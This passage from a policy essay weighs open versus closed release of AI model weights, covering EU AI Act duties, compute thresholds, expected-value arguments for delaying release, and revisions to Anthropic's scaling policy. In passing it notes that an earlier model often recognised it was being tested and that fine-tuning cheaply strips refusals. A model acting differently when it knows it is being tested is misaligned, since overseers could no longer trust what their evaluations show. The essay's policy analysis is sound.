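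*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, an academic proposal for tiered access, warns that a base model's test results don't carry over to its derivatives. This warning also applies to the company frameworks. Meta and OpenAI have so far addressed the problem by imitating an attacker before release, which covers only the derivatives they anticipate.

### What changes under EU law

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, but the EU's AI Act is law, and it applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU whether or not their weights are public. A few of its duties depend on release status. The table shows how they apply to a developer that the Act treats as a model's "provider".

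| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
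| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The developer of a small model family therefore has somewhat more paperwork if it closes the family than if it opens it. For the most capable models, which fall outside the exemption, as Constantin noted, the duties are the same for open and closed releases. But an open release can make them harder to carry out, since the developer may never hear of a serious incident on somebody else's server.

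The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model like Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion parameters active at a time, would reach this threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Developers have trained recent large models on tens of trillions of tokens, and reinforcement learning adds more computation. The model is therefore probably near or above the threshold, though only Meta knows the real figure.

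The Act's exemption also requires a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and pass on the model, as well as public weights and information about the architecture. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. The Muse licence requires a separate agreement from companies above a revenue limit, so Muse Spark Open would probably miss the exemption even if it posed no systemic risk. Models under Apache 2.0, such as Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B, are much more likely to qualify.

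Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. That deadline stays the same even if the provider releases the next version as a closed model.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider under the AI Act. Tse and colleagues summarise the test as whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use computation as the main indicator, with a modifier becoming a provider after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

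The clinic company from earlier is far below this threshold. If its 1,600 notes average 1,000 fragments each and it trains on them three times, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion fragments, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about a million times what the company used. The company may still have duties because of what its product does in a clinic, but this fine-tuning doesn't make it the provider of a general-purpose model.

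The one-third rule spares ordinary fine-tuners obligations they couldn't meet. It also leaves out most people who make a model more dangerous, because doing so takes so little computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the 300 million tokens of further training were about one six-hundredth of the amount needed for the rule to apply. A regulator could argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk regardless of the computation used, but would have to depart from the main indicator.

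A fork that took over development of Llama might eventually cross the threshold. Its maintainers would then have to document their changes, though an open-source licence could exempt them from some of that documentation. They still wouldn't inherit a duty to repair other people's derivatives.

### Older versions, derivatives and notice to users

The rules concentrate on the moment of release, so they offer less to people who already depend on a model.

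| Text | Older versions | Derivatives | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | No; it concerns forthcoming models | Testers consider how others might enhance the model | Model cards and guides; no warning of a change in status |
| Meta, April 2026 | Meta may reassess them, and updates a report after a major incident | Fine-tuning tests before open release; minor changes inherit the original rating | Published reports; no warning of a change in status |
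| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | Platforms and others respond if a released model becomes unacceptable | Yes; modified versions count towards the zone | Documentation of risks; no warning of a change in status |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new assessment if the deployment changes significantly | OpenAI's own distilled models, if they turn out unexpectedly capable | Safety findings with major releases; no warning of a change in status |
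| EU AI Act | Yes, with extra time for models from before August 2025 | Yes, when the modifier becomes a provider | Technical information for companies that build on non-exempt models; no warning of a change in status |

Thinking Machines' proposal leaves fine-tunes under the provider's control, but only until it publishes the weights.

Meta's rule on inherited ratings covers small changes to a frontier model and requires at least equivalent safeguards. Meta can apply this rule to a model it runs, but it can't make someone who downloads the weights keep the safeguards, so the rule doesn't protect against dangerous forks. Meta also requires mitigations "throughout the model lifecycle" for any model that reaches an operational threshold, but it can't guarantee them once other people hold copies.

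The clinic company would not have learned from any of these texts that Meta was going to close its flagship in April 2026. Thresholds could give some indirect warning if developers published scores while a model was in training. Llama's users might then have seen a successor's score approaching 75% and started to plan for a closed release. But Meta publishes its reports around the time of release, when it has already decided whether the model will be open.

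## Whether to commit to threshold rules in advance

Meta's April 2026 thresholds came too late to be an advance commitment for Muse Spark. The case for committing before a model is tested is that release is irreversible, commercial pressure is strongest when a company has to decide, and a known rule lets users plan and outsiders check whether the company followed it. There is an objection to each point, and these objections affect what kind of rule is worth having.

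### Reasons to settle the rule early

Nobody can take back published weights, so the decision to publish them deserves particular care. A company could take that care one model at a time, but writing the rule down early helps because people judge badly under pressure. By the time the test results come in, the company has paid for the training, staff have worked towards a launch date, and a rival may have released something better that week. A score just over the threshold will probably look less alarming than it would have a year earlier.

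Companies that sell access, as Meta now does, profit from keeping weights private, so the pressure doesn't always favour publishing. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a company may also publish too readily, because an open model undercuts a competitor's product while strangers suffer the harm from misuse. A useful rule would therefore also state which results lead to publication. If Meta had published such a rule and its test scores before April 2026, outsiders would have had a much better idea of whether it closed Muse Spark for safety or for money.

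A threshold rule would help users less than a fixed date or a promise of notice. The clinic company would know what could make Meta close the next model, but not whether the model would reach the threshold. It could prepare for both outcomes, which is better than being surprised but costs more than preparing for one.

Outsiders can check compliance only if the developer publishes its results as well as its rule. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework didn't require one. Outsiders can repeat the tests on open weights, and a score above the threshold would show that the developer either broke its rule or tested badly. That would be too late to withhold the model, but it could still improve the developer's next decision.

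### A calculation about waiting

An example with invented numbers shows when it is worth delaying a release for more testing. Publishing a model's weights brings one unit of benefit a month for the next 24 months. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, which would cause *H* units of harm if the weights were public. Three more months of testing would reveal the danger, and the developer would then keep the weights private.

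Publishing now is worth 24 − 0.1*H* units on average. Waiting brings 21 months of benefit in the 90% of cases where the model is safe, which averages 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 units. Waiting is therefore better when *H* is more than 51, a little over twice the model's full benefit of 24 units. Of the 5.1 units of benefit lost by waiting, 2.7 come from the three months that users of a safe model lose, and 2.4 from the benefits that a dangerous model would have brought alongside its harm.

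A real test can miss a dangerous model, in which case the developer publishes it three months late and the world gets 21 units of benefit and *H* units of harm. It can also raise a false alarm, in which case a safe model stays private and brings no benefit. If the test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly stops a share *f* of safe ones, the expected value of waiting is 18.9(1 − *f*) + 0.1(1 − *s*)(21 − *H*).

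| Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly withheld | Waiting beats publishing now when *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 51 |
| 70% | 0% | 64 |
| 50% | 0% | 81 |
| 100% | 10% | 70 |
| 50% | 10% | 119 |
| 0% | 0% | Never |

Withholding one safe model in ten by mistake raises the figure more than missing three dangerous ones in ten, because most models in the example are safe. A developer that sets a very cautious threshold should expect false alarms to be the main drawback.

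For the worst dangers, the developer also has to consider never publishing the weights. Suppose the test misses half of dangerous models and *H* is 1,000. The average loss is then 76 units from publishing now and about 30 from waiting, while never publishing loses only the benefits of release. A rule of "publish unless the test finds something" would be a mistake here, even though it's better than not testing. When the test is weak and the possible harm is very large, the rule should require positive evidence that the model is safe.

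It is hard to say how weak the tests are in practice, but Anthropic (2026) gives a discouraging account in a post explaining changes to its safety policy. Once its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. So three months may not be enough to settle the question, and a longer wait has greater drawbacks.

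Tse and colleagues warn that estimates of the remaining risk are even less certain for open weights, because safety training may not survive later changes. The estimates are also less certain when a model recognises tests, as the first Muse Spark often did.

This uncertainty is a stronger argument against setting a precise threshold than against deciding in advance. Someone has to interpret an ambiguous result, and without a rule they do it in the weeks before a launch. Anthropic's practice was to add the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For open weights, the equivalent is to withhold the model until there is better evidence, which is much worse for users than an extra filter would be.

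Thresholds also go out of date. A test may become too easy, or defenders may fix the weaknesses that made an ability dangerous. Commey suggests that a developer state in advance what would reopen a decision, such as new weights from another country, a large fall in the cost of running models, or a failure to deploy promised protections. A yearly review would help too, if the developer scheduled it well away from a launch.

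### When a rival may publish anyway

A developer can object that withholding a model achieves nothing if someone else publishes one just as dangerous. Özcan and colleagues write that one company can already freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release. Judging a release by its marginal risk is attractive because it accounts for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues cautions that marginal risk is hard to estimate because the effects of a release depend on context. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

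A threshold for marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but finds the baseline unclear for many risks. It could be a world with no AI systems, one with rivals' current systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. Including systems that rivals are expected to release would be worse still, because every company could then justify reckless behaviour by saying the others will be reckless too.

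The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a limit set as a percentage of existing risk could permit enormous harm in one field and forbid trivial harm in another.

Even a limit in absolute terms can fail if the baseline moves. Suppose five developers each promise not to publish a model that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, compared with the models already available. If the chance starts at 0.1% and each developer publishes two models in a year that each use the full allowance, then without anyone breaking a promise, the chance rises to 2.1%, or 21 times what it was.

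A fixed baseline would prevent this. If all five measured from the original 0.1% and agreed to cap the total increase at one percentage point, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would not. But a single company can't enforce such a limit, and the developer of the sixth model would have to hold it back because of what the others had published. That developer would have a strong commercial reason to leave the agreement.

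The chance that a rival will release a similar model is also a weaker reason to release than it seems. Suppose, in the waiting example, that a rival has a 50% chance of publishing an equally capable model today. If it does, the developer's own release adds neither harm nor benefit, because everyone can use the rival's model. The decision therefore depends only on the case where the rival doesn't publish, and in that case waiting is still better when *H* exceeds 51.

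A rival's release is a reason to publish only if it reduces the harm that publishing would add by more than it reduces the added benefit. That could happen if attackers switched to the rival's model at once while hospitals and small software projects couldn't. The developer may lose customers while it waits, but this is a private cost and doesn't make publication safer.

### Whom withholding delays

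Commey built a mathematical model around this difference, with three groups of users: sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, spread across many organisations. While a developer withholds its weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for an adequate substitute. They might develop one, download a foreign model or buy access through an intermediary, and attackers might also steal the weights.

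Each of these two groups finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model is equally useful to both groups, this probability is also the share of the model's capability that immediate release would add for the group at that date. After one year, it is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. For opportunistic attackers, who hardly ever find a substitute, it is close to 100%.

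Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives an advantage in access to the capability to whichever side finds substitutes faster, sophisticated attackers or defenders. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because a release that helps defenders more than state agencies could still give thousands of petty criminals access to the model.

To compare policies as a whole, Commey calculates welfare as

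*W* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) (benefit − harm) d*t* − *I*,

where *ρ* is the rate at which later effects count for less and *I* is a one-off cost, for example for weights that nobody can recall. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm includes opportunistic misuse and also grows with the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, more than in proportion when the gap is large. Defenders reduce the gap more if many of them have the model, since different people look after different software.

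With the illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the weights for 1.72 years and then publish them (*W* = −1.07). Publishing at once with safeguards is nearly as good (−1.11), followed by permanent controlled access (−1.46) and publishing with minimal restrictions (−1.96). Safeguards help even though sophisticated attackers remove them, because they deter some casual misuse. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

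The ranking of policies depends heavily on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6%, publication after a period for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases with a wider range of inputs and in 7.7% with a narrower range. Reasonable people who accept the same model could therefore still disagree about publishing because they put in different numbers. The percentages are shares of the input combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right.

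This is why Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". A rule based only on a hacking test score would treat two models with the same score alike, even if publishing them would have different effects. One model might run on a single office machine and match what attackers have had for months, so publishing it would mainly help small defenders. The other might be the first of its kind and need at least 64 specialised processors, as Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Publishing that model would give well-funded groups a new ability, while a local hospital still couldn't run it.

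A rule that included everything Commey's model requires would be hard to check. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes and how often access leads to working protection. A company could choose convenient guesses for them, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. A simple threshold leaves out relevant facts but is much easier to check. Commey's model also assumes that a developer can commit to its announced policy, so it can't show whether a developer would keep its promise under commercial pressure.

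A developer can withhold weights from the public and still share them with some people who have a good use for them. Commey proposes that operators of critical systems keep a vetted model on their own machines, and the developer need not publish that model. In an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the operators could then analyse an attack without relying on a hosted service that might refuse. Researchers could have similar arrangements, although sharing weights always carries some risk of a leak.

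### What happened to Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the best record of what happens to a threshold commitment over time. The company adopted it in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks, and has kept a log of changes. Because Anthropic's models have always been closed, the policy covers safeguards and training, not whether to host or publish a model.

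Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy tied required safeguards to levels of model ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

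Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some made the policy stricter or more transparent, for instance by adding thresholds and letting the trust that oversees the company request outside reviews. Others reduced the company's commitments.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests chosen in advance with a broader argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, and moved from assessments every three months to every six |
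| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider threat from a security standard, in the same month that it first applied that level of safeguards |
| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do |
| July 2026 | Specified that its threshold for automated AI research doesn't apply if overall progress is constant or slowing |

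Several of these changes had respectable reasons. Anthropic explained in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, the two kinds of error in the waiting example. The company was trying to reduce both. But an outsider can check a fixed test more easily than a broad argument, so the added flexibility made the policy harder to verify.

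Anthropic's February 2026 change was the most serious. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and saw little reason to expect other companies to keep theirs if Anthropic couldn't.

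Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so the rewrite broke no procedure, but its timing supports the critics. Anthropic restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where it expected some requirements to be impossible for one company to meet. An advance commitment is supposed to matter when it becomes very hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped this one before then.

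Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. It will delay development if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors have strong protections, it will match them or delay until it can. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and outsiders will usually know less.

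Anthropic credits the earlier policy with pushing the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging other developers to adopt similar frameworks. The company has also kept some narrower promises. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for others to ask for the evidence.

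On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the later statement on what it expected from future models. Judgement can therefore bring a rule into force earlier, as well as later, than a test of the current model would.

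On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training. Anthropic did something close to what it had stopped promising nine months before. A company can evidently hold back without a binding commitment, but its customers and rivals could not have planned for the pause.

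In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Rules for the whole industry would address the complaint that a careful company loses ground to careless ones, and no company could rewrite them alone.

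Other developers' promises show a similar pattern. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 within nine months, after giving a rough timetable, and Meta kept its promise to open Muse Spark 1.2. Both promises were short-term, and the companies could keep them without anyone else's help. There are too few cases to be sure, but developers seem more likely to keep a limited promise about the next few months than a demanding one about abilities they haven't yet built.

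### When a law overrides a promise

A law can also prevent a developer from keeping a commitment. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, part of a draft list that also covers medicine and solar power. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, the commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

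The draft has its own capability thresholds. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (荣, 2026), the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, but their published versions are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds two trillion parameters, but it is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

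AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through an API, so developers can still sell access from China. This could cause problems for a developer that hosts a model first and publishes it later. Suppose Alibaba launches a three-trillion-parameter model as a service and promises to publish the weights after six months. Foreign customers can use the service, but the weights aren't yet public, so publishing them might count as a restricted export. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that permission might be easy to obtain, but Alibaba's ability to keep its promise would still partly depend on a ministry.

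Developers perhaps should not commit in advance to threshold rules for opening some models. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) describes a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained with key sensitive national data. If the ban took effect, developers could not keep a promise to open such a model to users abroad.

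Because the exemption protects what is already public, it could also give a developer worried about the final rules a reason to publish quickly, cutting short the hosted period in which it might have found a dangerous flaw. This is speculation about a draft, and China already requires exporters to register the listed technologies in the meantime, which may discourage a rush.

A developer can prepare for such laws by stating that its promise to publish applies only where publishing is legal, and by promising an alternative where it isn't, such as longer support for the previous open version.

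### Four designs compared

The table gives an example of each main type of commitment. All the numbers are invented except the 75%, which is the trigger for Meta's harder cyber tests.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Withhold the weights if the model scores 75% or more on a named hacking test after hostile fine-tuning | Outsiders can check it, and a rival's release doesn't change it | It ignores what attackers and defenders can already get, and the test may age |
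| Threshold adjusted for marginal risk | Withhold if the score is more than five points above the best open model's | The developer doesn't withhold what everyone already has | Small steps add up, and rivals move the limit |
| Fixed delay | Publish six months after the hosted launch | Users know the date, and defenders get time | Time alone doesn't make a dangerous model safe |
| Procedure, notice and support | Publish the test results before the weights, give six months' notice of a closure, and maintain old versions for two years | The developer controls nearly every part, and users can plan | It permits the release of a dangerous model |

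Suppose a model scores 82% after fine-tuning and the best open model scores 80%. The developer has hosted its model for six months and just published the test results. The fixed threshold would require it to withhold the weights, while the other three designs would allow it to release them. If the best open model scored only 60%, the marginal rule would also block the release, but the fixed delay and the procedural promise would still allow it.

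The fixed threshold suits the most serious dangers, where the possible harm is large enough to justify many false alarms. It is also the only one of the four rules that can stop a series of small increases in risk. Its drawbacks are greatest when similar weights are already widely available, because withholding the model then deprives defenders and researchers of it but does little to limit attackers. The marginal rule handles that case better, and a developer could reasonably use it for moderate dangers such as ordinary fraud. The rule should state which models belong to the baseline and limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

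A delay is useful only if people use the time. In Commey's model, a period of exclusive access for defenders succeeds if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. With the illustrative rates, a three-month period succeeds 42% of the time, and an unlimited one only 72%. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, even a year may succeed only 11% of the time. Developers' delays have varied widely. The largest GPT-2 model was released 264 days after its announcement, while Kimi K3's weights were released 11 days after its hosted launch.

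*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that the developer publish the weights only after a hosted period, and only if it is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. This is safer than committing to a fixed release date, but users lose some of the certainty that a fixed date gives them.

Promises about procedure and notice are worth making, even though they don't settle whether a model is too dangerous to publish. They require relatively little of a developer, don't depend on rivals, and would have helped Llama's users in April 2026. They also combine well with a threshold. A developer could publish a fixed limit for a few catastrophic abilities, judge models below it by marginal risk, and promise notice and support in every case.

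Such a combination would also need a rule for how it can be changed. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can loosen a commitment without warning. A developer could instead tighten its rules immediately but wait six months before applying a looser one, and keep any model already in training under the old rule. It could still abandon this commitment, but it would have to do so openly and before the launch that made the old rule inconvenient.

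Giving notice can conflict with safety. If a model unexpectedly crosses a threshold a week before its planned release, the developer can't give six months' warning that it will withhold the weights, and it shouldn't publish them just to keep that promise. It could start the support period for the previous open version on the day it announces the closure. The clinic company would then get two years of fixes and have time to choose another model.
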